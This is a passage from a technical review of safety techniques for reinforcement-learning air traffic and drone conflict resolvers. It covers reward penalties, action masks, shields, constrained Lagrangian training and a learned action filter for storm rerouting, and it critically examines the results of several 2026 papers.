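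None of these papers reports training the same agent with both kinds of reward. The closest thing to evidence is the share of remaining near-collisions in the Dallas simulations that involved one drone from each company. With unequal drones, that share was about 75% for learned fleets and about a third for rule-based fleets on the same routes. With identical drones, the shares were 87% and 57%. This is consistent with separately trained and separately rewarded fleets coordinating worse with each other than within themselves, but it doesn't show whether the rewards or the separate networks are the cause.

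### Why a larger penalty does not become a guarantee

With a penalty $P$ and a charge $c$, the best policy ignores any risk that each advisory would reduce by less than $c/P$. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lowers this threshold from 0.001 to 0.00001, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. An infinite penalty would be useless for training, because if every policy that the network can represent has some chance of a collision, they all have an expected reward of minus infinity and the algorithm can't rank them. Very large finite penalties also favor waiting more. In the hovering example, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 means that a 1% chance of a near-collision is enough to keep the aircraft away from the crossing permanently.

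Constrained training would at least spare the designer the choice of an exchange rate, but its limit, too, applies only to an average.

Some failures don't come from the choice of reward weights. The AAM-Gym agent's risk ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.49 with the same reward weights and network because the traffic was unfamiliar. No penalty during training can correct an output for a situation that training never included. Researchers later added a separate safety module to the Brittain and Wei agent. Speed changes may also be unable to resolve some encounters. Brittain and Wei suspected that some random arrivals in their sector made 3 miles of separation impossible, and they would have passed those cases to a human controller.

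A reward has to produce a good policy, even if it doesn't provide the guarantee, and the 2020 experiments make it plausible that graded penalties do this better than sparse ones. An agent that chose its advisories at random lost separation for 12 to 20 of the 30 aircraft in each run, so early in training the agent would have received even a sparse penalty constantly. By the end of training, one pair lost separation in 200 runs. At that point a sparse penalty provides almost no information, while a graded one still distinguishes a pass at 4 miles from a pass at 9.

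However, Ribeiro and colleagues' agent resolved nearly all conflicts with only a sparse penalty, after training in traffic dense enough to make losses of separation frequent. Graded penalties probably help most when such losses are rare, but none of these studies trained the same agent with and without a graded penalty, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

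## Fixed manoeuvre sets, action masks and shields

Reward weights discourage dangerous manoeuvres, but the policy can still choose them. A designer can instead remove manoeuvres from the policy's options, either permanently or only where they would do harm. Two papers from January 2026, by researchers at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and the British air traffic control company NATS, start with permanent restrictions. A human controller can give each aircraft well over 100 different instructions, including 72 headings in steps of 5 degrees. One paper reduces this number to make a neural network easier to train, and the other to make a rule-based program's plans easier to check.

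### Turns of ten degrees

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network trained to direct two airliners through an artificial sector at the same altitude. Every six seconds, the interval between British radar updates, the network chooses one of five actions: turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A 70-degree turn therefore takes seven instructions where a controller would give one, and each instruction takes up radio time and the pilot's attention.

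To reduce this chatter, Carvell and colleagues added a penalty that depends on $n_s$, the number of steps since the last instruction:

$$r_a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_s}{10} - 1 & \text{if } n_s < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty fades over one minute, and every new instruction resets it. If the count starts at zero, a single turn incurs a total penalty of 5.5 before weighting. Seven turns incur 38.5 if spaced a minute apart but only 11.5 if made in consecutive steps. The network therefore learns to issue its turns in bursts.

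The turns are stacked after training. When the network outputs a turn, the software changes the commanded heading by 10 degrees, leaves the aircraft's position unchanged and queries the network again. It stops when the network outputs "do nothing" or an action for the other aircraft, then issues the accumulated turn as one instruction. During training the aircraft would have flown for six seconds between queries, so the network receives slightly unfamiliar inputs. This probably matters little, because a 10-degree turn takes longer than six seconds to fly, so an aircraft given several turns in a row is always still completing an earlier one.

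Carvell and colleagues compared this network with one that could order turns of up to 90 degrees in 10-degree steps, which gives 37 actions for two aircraft. The averages come from 100 test runs of 30 simulated minutes each.

| Task | Actions | Stacking | Instructions per run | Runs with a loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the route, no penalty for instructions | 5 | no | 113 | not part of the task |
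| Follow the route | 5 | no | 14.5 | not part of the task |
| Follow the route | 5 | yes | 7.2 | not part of the task |
| Follow the route | 37 | no | 6.3 | not part of the task |
| Follow the route and keep 5 miles apart | 5 | yes | 81.2 | 1 |
| Follow the route and keep 5 miles apart | 37 | no | 126.3 | 9 |

The difference between one and nine losses is too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. But it comes from one trained network of each kind, and retraining the same design can give a different result. Longer training might also help the larger set more than the smaller one.

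The average avoidance run took 81 instructions, or one per aircraft every 44 seconds, which exceeds the limit of 30 per aircraft in the paper's success criteria. The paper's illustration is more encouraging than this average, with two aircraft on opposite routes passing 18 miles apart after seven instructions.

Nothing in this system blocks a loss of separation. The network keeps the aircraft apart because of another reward term, which depends on their present distance $d$ and on the closest distance $d_s$ they will reach without further instructions, both in nautical miles:

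$$r_s = -\left(1 - \frac{d}{150}\right) e^{-(d_s/5)^2} \quad \text{for } d < 150$$

For the two head-on airliners in the earlier example, 40 miles apart and due to pass at 2 miles, the penalty is 0.62 per step. A turn that raises the predicted distance to 5 miles cuts the penalty to 0.27, and one that raises it to 10 miles cuts the penalty to 0.01. The reward therefore favours passing well clear of the legal minimum, on headings that remain safe if radio contact fails. However, a reward does not guarantee separation, and one loss of separation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

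The five actions can be stacked to produce a turn of any multiple of 10 degrees, so the set restricts the choice at each query but hardly restricts the resulting turn. It excludes any change of speed or altitude.

### Lanes, levels and a simulated hour

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent Mallard, a rule-based planner with no neural network. It is for airspace in which aircraft follow predefined satellite-guided routes, each with a centreline and a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles away on each side. The planner assigns lanes and flight levels, and sometimes speeds, rather than choosing headings freely.

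The lane spacing keeps two opposing aircraft apart if they move to the outer lanes on opposite sides of the centreline. These lanes are 7 miles apart, so the aircraft remain at least 5 miles apart if each stays within 1 mile of its lane. If one aircraft stays on the centreline, the nearest lane is only 3.5 miles away, so the planner must move both aircraft or separate them in some other way.

Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

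1. Give each aircraft in the sector, and each one due within 15 minutes, the most efficient plan for its route, as if there were no conflicts.
2. Simulate all plans together for the next hour, with variations in wind and pilot response. Simulate also a loss of radio contact, in which the aircraft carry on for 15 minutes without new instructions.
3. Take the earliest conflict and classify it by the two aircraft's relative vertical movement, heading and speed. Look up the ranked remedies for that class. For a head-on conflict, a lane change comes first, followed by a descent and a climb.
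4. Insert the highest-ranked remedy into the two plans and simulate the whole sector again.
5. If a conflict remains, return to step 3. If no remedy works, undo the last change and try the next one. Accept the first set of plans that has no conflicts.

A further rule stops the search from looping. Once a remedy has moved an aircraft to the right, later remedies can move it further right but not back until the two aircraft have passed each other. The instructions depend on events rather than clock times. For example, an aircraft returns to its route when it has passed the other one, so the plan still makes sense if the wind delays both.

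The simulation covers more than the two aircraft in conflict, which is its main advantage over a pairwise rule. But it tests only a sample of possible futures. If a plan passes in 100 randomly drawn futures, its true failure rate could still be 3%. The results also depend on the simulator's models of aircraft and weather, and on whether crews comply with their clearances.

In the version of the algorithm that Kent and colleagues published, the search stops after three successive remedies. This limit matters in busy traffic because the search would fail if four unrelated conflicts in the coming hour each needed its own remedy, even if all four were easy to resolve. They note that the limit can be raised, but with six remedies per conflict, three levels already allow up to 258 altered plans, and a fourth adds as many as 1,296 more.

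When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied flight levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this fallback as a failure in their tests. The algorithm doesn't simulate the fallback, so it doesn't check whether other aircraft occupy the levels in between.

Much of Mallard remains a proposal. The planner can represent plans, run the simulation, classify conflicts and apply the common remedies. British controllers who walked through examples found the reasoning familiar and the manoeuvres sound. In early tests on a few training scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without causing new ones, but the paper gives no success rate, delay or computing time. Kent and colleagues plan to run the full set of exercises and compare Mallard with human controllers.

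Mallard's lanes and levels would suit a learned policy too. A network could rank the remedies while the simulation still determined whether each was accepted. A bad ranking would then waste time and reduce efficiency, but it would not put an unchecked plan into effect. Neither paper tries this.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

An action mask removes manoeuvres for one decision at a time. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give the operation in general form. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $A_{ok}(s)$ the set of allowed actions. The masked policy is

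$$\pi_{mask}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{ok}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} & \text{if } a \in A_{ok}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy holds its heading with probability 0.7, turns left with 0.2 and turns right with 0.1, and the mask excludes holding. The remaining two probabilities add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives 0.67 for left and 0.33 for right.

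After masking, a left turn is still twice as likely as a right turn. The mask doesn't rank the two turns, and if the network nearly always held its heading in such states during training, it may never have learned to compare them. Adding a mask after training can therefore leave the choice to probabilities that are a poor guide to which turn is better.

If the policy gives every allowed action a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero. For this case, Heck and colleagues define the choice as uniform among the allowed actions.

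A mask blocks forbidden actions from the first training step, even on a network with random weights, whereas a penalty makes them less likely only after the agent has chosen them, usually many times. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) describes a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which masking did better than penalties in a real-time strategy game. Their agents kept some of the trained behaviour after the mask was removed. For an aircraft, this partial retention is a reason to keep the mask on in service, because the agent never experienced the consequences of a blocked manoeuvre during training.

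A mask can also be too strict. If it enforces a rule about normal turns, the agent can't break that rule when a collision threatens unless the designer foresaw the emergency and wrote an exception, whereas a penalty would still allow the turn.

### Masks for headings and speeds

When headings are continuous, the allowed actions form intervals rather than a list, and an aircraft ahead can split the allowed range in two. For example, if an intruder approaches head-on and flies straight, and the ownship can turn up to 30 degrees either way at constant speed, the ownship must turn at least 8.6 degrees left or 20.1 degrees right to avoid a loss of separation.

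The simplest solution is to offer headings in fixed steps. With 5-degree steps, the mask leaves seven of 13 options: left turns of 10 to 30 degrees and right turns of 25 and 30 degrees. It excludes the 20-degree right turn, which is less than a tenth of a degree short of the requirement. Finer steps leave out less of the permitted range but give the network more actions to learn.

Another method rescales the network's output range to cover only the allowed headings. This works well when those headings form a single interval. When they form two intervals joined end to end, a tiny change in the network's output can reverse the manoeuvre. For example, a proposed right turn of just under 11 degrees would become a left turn of about 9 degrees, while a slightly larger proposal would become a right turn of 20 degrees. Grams describes an alternative in which the network proposes one value inside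 each interval and a score is used to choose between them.

Masking here means changing which actions are available before the policy chooses one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines safety filters that correct the action after the policy has chosen it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to imitate a mask for aircraft avoiding storms.

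In Grams's obstacle-avoidance experiments, masking a list of discrete actions was the only effective method when training had not included the restrictions. When training did include them, the best method depended on the task. This supports applying the mask from the start of training, at least for simulated obstacles.

The allowed speeds also split into two separate ranges, because an aircraft at a crossing can pass ahead of the other one or behind it. Suppose two airliners flying at 400 knots on perpendicular routes are each 40 miles from the crossing point. If one holds its speed, the other has to fly below 335 knots or above 478 to stay at least 5 miles away. An agent that can change its speed by only 50 knots either way has no allowed action.

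### Rules of procedure and rules of separation

A mask can enforce two kinds of rule. Procedural rules limit instructions to forms that controllers use and crews can follow, for example by allowing only one change at a time or only headings in multiples of five degrees. Separation rules exclude instructions based on the positions of other aircraft. In software, both are lists of ones and zeros, but a procedural mask provides no protection from other traffic.

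In the head-on pair, an ordinary instruction can bring the aircraft closer together. "Turn right 10 degrees" is one of Carvell and colleagues' five actions, but if the intruder flies straight, it reduces the closest approach from 2 miles to about 1.5. An equally ordinary left turn of 10 degrees increases it to 5.5 miles.

Procedural rules can still help indirectly. They make an aircraft's behaviour easier for others to predict, and learning is easier with a smaller set of sensible instructions. However, these benefits would only improve average performance, and tests would have to confirm them.

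### What a shield adds

A velocity-obstacle mask checks whether the next command leads to a loss of separation if everyone then flies straight. A shield asks whether safety is still attainable after the command. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute one. The designer writes down a safety property, such as "never lose separation", and a model with a finite set of states, the available actions and the probabilities of what follows. A program then calculates the risk of every action in every state:

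$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{min}(s')$$

Here $V_{min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of violating the property from the next state $s'$. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. It can mask disallowed actions before the policy chooses, or replace a disallowed choice afterwards.

If the intruder in the head-on pair flies straight and the ownship can turn up to 30 degrees left without delay, a shield with $\delta = 0$ would let the ownship fly straight until about 53 seconds before the closest approach. Until then, a 30-degree turn would still preserve 5 miles. The velocity-obstacle mask would already exclude flying straight at the start, 180 seconds before the closest approach. The shield therefore leaves the policy more freedom, but it does not make the policy turn early and gently, so the reward still has to achieve that.

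Unlike a one-step mask, a shield with a threshold of zero allows an action only if every state it could lead to has at least one zero-risk action. If the flight starts in such a state and the model is right, the shield never runs out of safe actions, so it provides safety by construction in the full sense.

A positive threshold gives much weaker protection. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident and otherwise returns the aircraft to a perfectly safe state, a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ allows it every time. After 100 repetitions, the chance that an accident has occurred is 63%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen threshold, but for positive thresholds this can only apply to each action separately. Heck and colleagues point out that probabilistic shields that judge actions locally do not bound the risk of the whole run.

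Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep the total probability of an accident within a positive limit and leave every safe policy alone. Their argument also applies to a simple traffic case. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to meet an intruder from the left or from the right, and a shortcut has a 0.2% risk of a loss of separation either way. The overall limit is 0.1%. A policy that takes the shortcut only with intruders from the left meets the limit exactly, while one that always takes it has twice the permitted risk. Both policies take the shortcut when the intruder comes from the left, so the shield can't distinguish them there. If it allows the shortcut, it has to block it for intruders from the right, which interferes with an equally safe policy that takes the shortcut only in that case.

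*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dilemma by having the agent divide its remaining risk allowance among the situations that might follow each step, before taking that step. In the traffic case, the agent would assign 0.2% to intruders from the left and nothing to intruders from the right, which averages 0.1%. The shield can then account for the risk the policy would take in the situation that doesn't occur, so it can allow every safe policy.

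The same paper addresses a more practical weakness of shields, which usually assume that the probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate ranges for these probabilities from sampled data and compute the shield for the worst values within each range. The limit holds if the true values lie in those ranges, which the method ensures with high confidence. For aircraft, the samples would have to come from traffic that behaves like the traffic in which the shield is later used.

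Model size is a harder obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated their software on small grid worlds with slippery tiles or a patrolling opponent, and say it is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state. For two aircraft at fixed speed and altitude, a grid of 100 by 100 relative positions and 36 relative headings has 360,000 states, which is manageable. A third aircraft raises the number to about 130 billion.

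*SARL*, a learned conflict resolver from 2026, brings the term "shield" into air traffic with its Kinematic Safety Shield, which applies aviation rules to the network's output at run time. The network issues only one kind of instruction at a time, such as a change of heading. In simulation, the complete system had higher success rates and was more efficient than other learned methods, but it also has a new network design, so the improvement can't be credited to the shield alone. No traffic model or proven property appears in the abstract, so the component seems closer to a rule-based mask than to a shield in Pranger and Könighofer's sense, and one system of this kind is weak evidence for shields in air traffic.

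### Where safety by construction fails

Most masks for aircraft assume something about what the other aircraft will do. Suppose both head-on airliners carry a separation mask with steps of 5 degrees, and each mask assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. The ownship's mask allows a 25-degree left turn and, by symmetry, the intruder's allows a 25-degree right turn. If the crews make these turns at the same time, the turns cancel out, as they did when the intruder turned the wrong way in the earlier example. The aircraft still pass at 2 miles and lose separation, even though each mask was correct under its own assumption.

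The problem would show up at the next update, and the masks would then require another change. That may well be enough when the conflict is three minutes away, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because the aircraft could make matching mistakes again with less time left. One solution is for a central program to test pairs of manoeuvres. Two aircraft with 13 headings each have 169 combinations, and ten aircraft have more than 100 billion. Mallard avoids listing them all by trying ranked remedies one conflict at a time. Another solution is to compute the shield against the intruder's worst possible behaviour, which Pranger and Könighofer's software supports. The protection then no longer depends on cooperation, but the shield blocks many manoeuvres that would be fine in practice, because it has to allow for the intruder turning any way at any moment.

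More aircraft also make empty masks more likely. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) points out that a manoeuvre which satisfies the constraint between two agents can violate the one with a third. A mask for several intruders allows only manoeuvres that are safe for all of them, so each new intruder can shrink the set. If no manoeuvre is left, the masking formula is undefined and the designer needs a separate rule. Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the actions with the lowest risk, which is sensible but no longer meets the threshold, while Mallard changes levels and calls a human.

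A fixed set of manoeuvres can be enough to leave the mask empty. Suppose a designer limits the head-on ownship to turns of at most 15 degrees for passenger comfort. The only safe turns are then between 8.6 and 15 degrees to the left. If another aircraft blocks that interval, the mask is empty, although a right turn of just over 20 degrees might have resolved both conflicts. That turn would have been available if the designer had kept wider turns for emergencies.

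## A constrained agent with a learned action filter for storm rerouting

Engineers can also combine penalties, a constraint and a mask in one system. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* for airliners that have to fly around moving thunderstorms and stay clear of one another. Their system, IDDPG-MAF, penalises violations in the reward and limits the expected safety cost during training. A second neural network corrects each heading before the aircraft flies it.

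### The task and its reward

The simulated airspace is 200 by 200 nautical miles at a single flight level. Aircraft fly at 400 knots and must stay 5 miles apart. The storm cells have radii of 10 to 25 miles and move at 50 to 90 knots. At each 12-second step, each aircraft can turn up to 30 degrees either way, and a run ends after 150 steps (30 minutes).

The learning method is a multi-aircraft version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two kinds of network together, actors and critics. An actor outputs a heading change, and a critic estimates the long-run reward of that change. Training adjusts the actor towards changes with higher estimates. The critic uses information about all aircraft during training, while each actor uses only its own aircraft's state. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Flight Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Hu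 and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that a decentralised agent outperformed earlier methods at rerouting around storms.

The reward weights are −10 for a loss of separation, −8 for entering a storm, −1 for a heading change, −0.5 for extra distance and +10 for reaching the exit. The heading and distance terms are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty for a loss of separation equals that for ten turns of 30 degrees. The storm and separation weights are so close that, oddly, an aircraft that must either enter a storm or risk losing separation gets a higher expected reward by taking the risk, unless the chance of a loss exceeds 80%.

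The discount factor is 0.95 per step, so the penalty for entering a storm five minutes ahead counts as 2.2 instead of 8. Ten minutes ahead, it counts as 0.6, which is less than the penalty for one full turn. The agent therefore has little incentive to make a large detour early.

### From a penalty to a constraint

Pang and colleagues tuned these weights by trial, which can be delicate. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simulated four-legged robot accumulated enormous safety costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

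Constrained training replaces the price of a violation with a limit on its expected cost. The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, which can include several costs, each with its own limit. In the version for several aircraft, each aircraft $i$ has its own state, action and safety cost, and the probability of the next joint state is a product:

$$P(s'_1,\dots,s'_n \mid s_1,\dots,s_n,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

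One aircraft's turn thus never physically moves another aircraft. The aircraft affect each other only through the rewards and costs.

To train a network on this problem, Pang and colleagues use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit $\epsilon$ into an adjustable penalty. With $J_r$ for the expected reward and $J_c$ for the expected safety cost,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

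The policy $\pi$ is trained to increase $L$. The standard rule for the multiplier $\lambda$, in the form that Achiam and colleagues give, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.01, the step size is 10 and the current policy has an expected cost of 0.05. Each update then raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, so violations become steadily more expensive until the policy avoids them. Once the cost has fallen to 0.005, each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05.

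Pang and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 but give neither an update rule nor a value for $\lambda$. If they held $\lambda$ constant, the constraint is just another fixed penalty on top of the penalties of 10 and 8 in the reward. Their pseudocode also doesn't record a separate safety cost or train a critic to predict one, so it's unclear how the cost term affects the actor.

They call this step Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, but the formula is the ordinary Lagrangian one. The real CPO, which Achiam and colleagues devised, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update and also limits how far one update can change the policy. This gives a bound on the cost after each update:

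$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the limit, $\delta$ is the largest permitted change, and $\alpha_c$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected cost. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and both $\delta$ and $\alpha_c$ set to 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 0.54, which is 54 times a limit of 0.01. CPO stayed much closer to its limit in the robot experiments.

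The plain Lagrangian has no such bound during training, but it isn't necessarily worse in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or beat CPO.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

A known weakness of Lagrangian training is that the cost oscillates around its limit. Stooke and colleagues explain this by comparing the multiplier $\lambda$ to a controller. The update rule adds up past excesses, so $\lambda$ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The penalty is then too high and pushes the cost well below the limit, which reduces reward. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the policy takes more risks and the cost overshoots again.

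Their remedy adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is rising. This damped the oscillations on simulated robots. The multiplier's starting value also matters. Achiam and colleagues started one at 1,000, which kept the cost within its limit but substantially reduced the reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a broadly recognised challenge even with a single multiplier, and *LOCU* (2026) reports sensitivity to the starting value and to the relative step sizes of policy and multiplier.

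In the storm experiments, the agent without the filter reduced its violation rate to 0.01 after about 4,000 training episodes, but the rate occasionally rose above the limit again after episode 14,000. With the filter, the rate fell below the limit after 3,000 episodes and stayed there until training ended at 20,000. The later increases without the filter look like multiplier oscillation, though DDPG can be unstable for other reasons.

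### What the limit covers

Pang and colleagues first require that, at every moment, the probability of being too close is below 1% for each pair of aircraft and for each aircraft and each storm. They then train on an expected cost. If a violation has a cost of 1, its expected cost in a single step equals its probability, so the two requirements are equivalent for that step.

A limit of 0.01 in each of 150 steps allows an average of 1.5 violating steps per flight. A limit of 0.01 on the flight's total cost is 150 times stricter and allows at most one flight in 100 to contain any violation. The formulas don't specify which limit applies, but the learning curves compare the total rate of violations with 0.01, which fits the stricter reading.

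Even on this reading, the limit applies to the average and not to each flight. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25, where 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other ten each have a cost of 100, four times the limit. The average cost is 10, well within the limit.

Experiments also show such gaps between the average and the worst cases. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian method had an average cost of about 17 per episode during training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 51 or more. The corresponding figures for CPO were 17 and 53.

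*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected, or average, cost can only be estimated, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many trajectories. About 300 flights without a violation are needed to be 95% confident that the violation rate is within a 1% limit.

Some papers use stricter constraints. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a budget, so the policy also needs some information about the trajectory so far. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains the highest cost in a trajectory, which for aircraft would be the worst intrusion, but it still takes an expectation. A fleet average can also hide one aircraft's bad record. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each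 agent its own multiplier, which rises when that agent misses its threshold.

### The filter

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that constrained training doesn't guarantee safe actions in operation, and they added the filter for this reason. It starts from a rule-based mask. The mask divides the compass into 12 bins of 30 degrees, one for each of 12 sensor probes with a range of 30 miles, and gives every bin one of three labels:

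- unsafe (0), if the heading leads to a loss of separation or into a storm
- desired (1), if it is safe and within 30 degrees of the direction to the exit
- undesired (0.5), if it is safe but points elsewhere.

A neural network called MAF-Net learns to apply these labels before the agent starts training. It receives random actions and learns to correct them through three output heads. Head 1 projects an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. Head 2 preserves a desired action. Head 3 penalises an undesired action in proportion to the square of its distance from a desired one. MAF-Net stays fixed while the agent trains.

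Although the rule already exists, a network provides a better training signal. A hard mask moves slightly different forbidden headings to the same edge, so the actor gets no information about which direction to improve in. MAF-Net's output changes smoothly with the proposed heading, so the critic's feedback can pass through it to the actor.

The bins are coarse compared with the turns that aircraft need. Suppose the head-on pair is now 30 miles apart, at the limit of the probes' range. The ownship flies due north, and the intruder's track runs 2 miles to its right. If the intruder flies straight, the ownship has to turn at least 11.5 degrees left or 26.8 degrees right. All the headings it can reach in one step lie in two bins, from 330 to 360 degrees and from 0 to 30, and both contain unsafe headings. If the mask blocks every bin that contains an unsafe heading, it blocks all of these headings,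 even though a left turn of 15 degrees is safe. If it judges each bin by its middle heading instead, it allows the whole left-hand bin, including a left turn of 5 degrees, which leads to a loss of separation unless a later turn corrects it. Pang and colleagues don't specify how the mask treats a bin with both safe and unsafe headings.

Replacing the rule with a network adds another source of error, because a network that imitates the mask may let through unsafe bins that the mask would always exclude. Pang and colleagues report no error rate for MAF-Net. If it let through an unsafe action in one of every 10,000 decisions, a full-length run with eight aircraft and 1,200 decisions would have an 11% chance of at least one unsafe action. Not every such action would end in a violation, but the system no longer has the mask's guarantee, which already depended on what the other aircraft do.

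This would be easy to fix because the system already computes the exact mask at every step as an input to MAF-Net. A final check of the corrected heading against the mask would catch any output that still falls in an unsafe bin, and the actor could still train through the smooth network.

The training procedure has a similar flaw, because the algorithm adds random noise for exploration after the filter has acted. The noise's standard deviation starts at 1 and falls to 0.03. If 1 corresponds to a turn of 30 degrees, early noise moves a heading from the middle of its bin into another bin about 60% of the time. The aircraft flies this noisy heading and the algorithm stores it for later learning, so the claim that only safe actions guide the learning can't be right for the early episodes. This does no harm in a simulator and may even help, because the critic can't learn to evaluate violations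 without examples of them. But it isn't safe exploration, and on a real aircraft the algorithm would have to add the noise before the filter.

### Results with four, six and eight aircraft

Pang and colleagues compared four methods over 100 runs at each traffic level. Fast Marching Tree is a conventional planner that grows a tree of possible routes through space and time. DDPG is an existing learned method that they adapted to storms, and IDDPG is their own agent without the filter. Each cell gives the percentage of losses of separation between aircraft, then the percentage of storm violations.

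| Aircraft | Fast Marching Tree | DDPG | IDDPG | IDDPG-MAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 12 / 1 | 2 / 8 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| 8 | 17 / 1 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The share of successful arrivals is always 100% minus the share of other outcomes, so it isn't a separate measure of performance. With eight aircraft, it was 82% for the planner, 95% for the unfiltered agent and 99% for the filtered one. The agent therefore beat the planner by 13 percentage points without the filter and by 17 with it.

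The unfiltered agent had no losses of separation between aircraft at any traffic level, so this test can't show whether the filter helps with conflict resolution. The filter did reduce storm violations, from 5% to 1% with eight aircraft. Pang and colleagues don't say whether these are percentages of runs or of individual flights. If they are percentages of runs, the difference is five runs against one, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in five. If they are percentages of flights, the sample is eight times as large and the improvement is convincing.

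The unfiltered agent's success is a little surprising, because Pang and colleagues define an aircraft's state as its own position and velocity and the storm cells, with no information about other aircraft. If that definition is complete, the agent can only have learned habits that usually keep aircraft apart, much as Ribeiro and colleagues' drones learned always to turn right. Such habits may be enough for eight aircraft in 40,000 square miles.

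The larger tests have the same limitation. Pang and colleagues report 99% arrivals with 45 aircraft and describe this as doubling today's maximum capacity. But the airspace measured 600 by 600 miles, so traffic was less dense than in the eight-aircraft test, with 8,000 square miles per aircraft instead of 5,000. An aircraft at 400 knots covers only 200 miles in 30 minutes, so either these runs lasted longer or the routes crossed only part of the airspace.

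### Noise, and two different detours

A further test adds random errors to the aircraft's movement by multiplying the distance flown in each step by $1 + u$, where $u$ is a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without error, a step is 1.33 miles long, so $\sigma = 0.5$ means a typical error of 0.67 miles.

| $\sigma$ | Aircraft losses (%) | Storm violations (%) | Exit reached (%) | Path length relative to a straight line |
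|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 92.5 | 1.59 |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 1.64 |

Pang and colleagues highlight the result at a noise level of 0.5, where aircraft losses were 1.5%. The rate was twice as high at 0.4, so differences of one or two percentage points are probably due to chance. The first row shows that the filtered agent loses separation in 1% of cases even without noise.

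The collapse at the bottom of the table matters less than it seems, because with $\sigma = 1$ an aircraft flies backwards in about one step in six, which no wind or sensor fault would cause. But the errors act only along the direction of flight, so the test omits crosswinds, which could push an aircraft sideways towards a storm or another aircraft. The agent also knows the storms' tracks exactly, an assumption that Pang and colleagues want to relax in future work.

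In the test without noise, routes were on average 33% longer than a straight line. In the ablation, which compared versions of the system with parts of the filter removed, the complete system's routes were only 8% longer. Over a straight-line distance of 150 miles, that is about 50 extra miles in the first test and 12 in the second. The two tests may have used different storms or traffic, but Pang and colleagues don't comment on the gap, so it is unclear how efficient the system is.

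### Which part does the work

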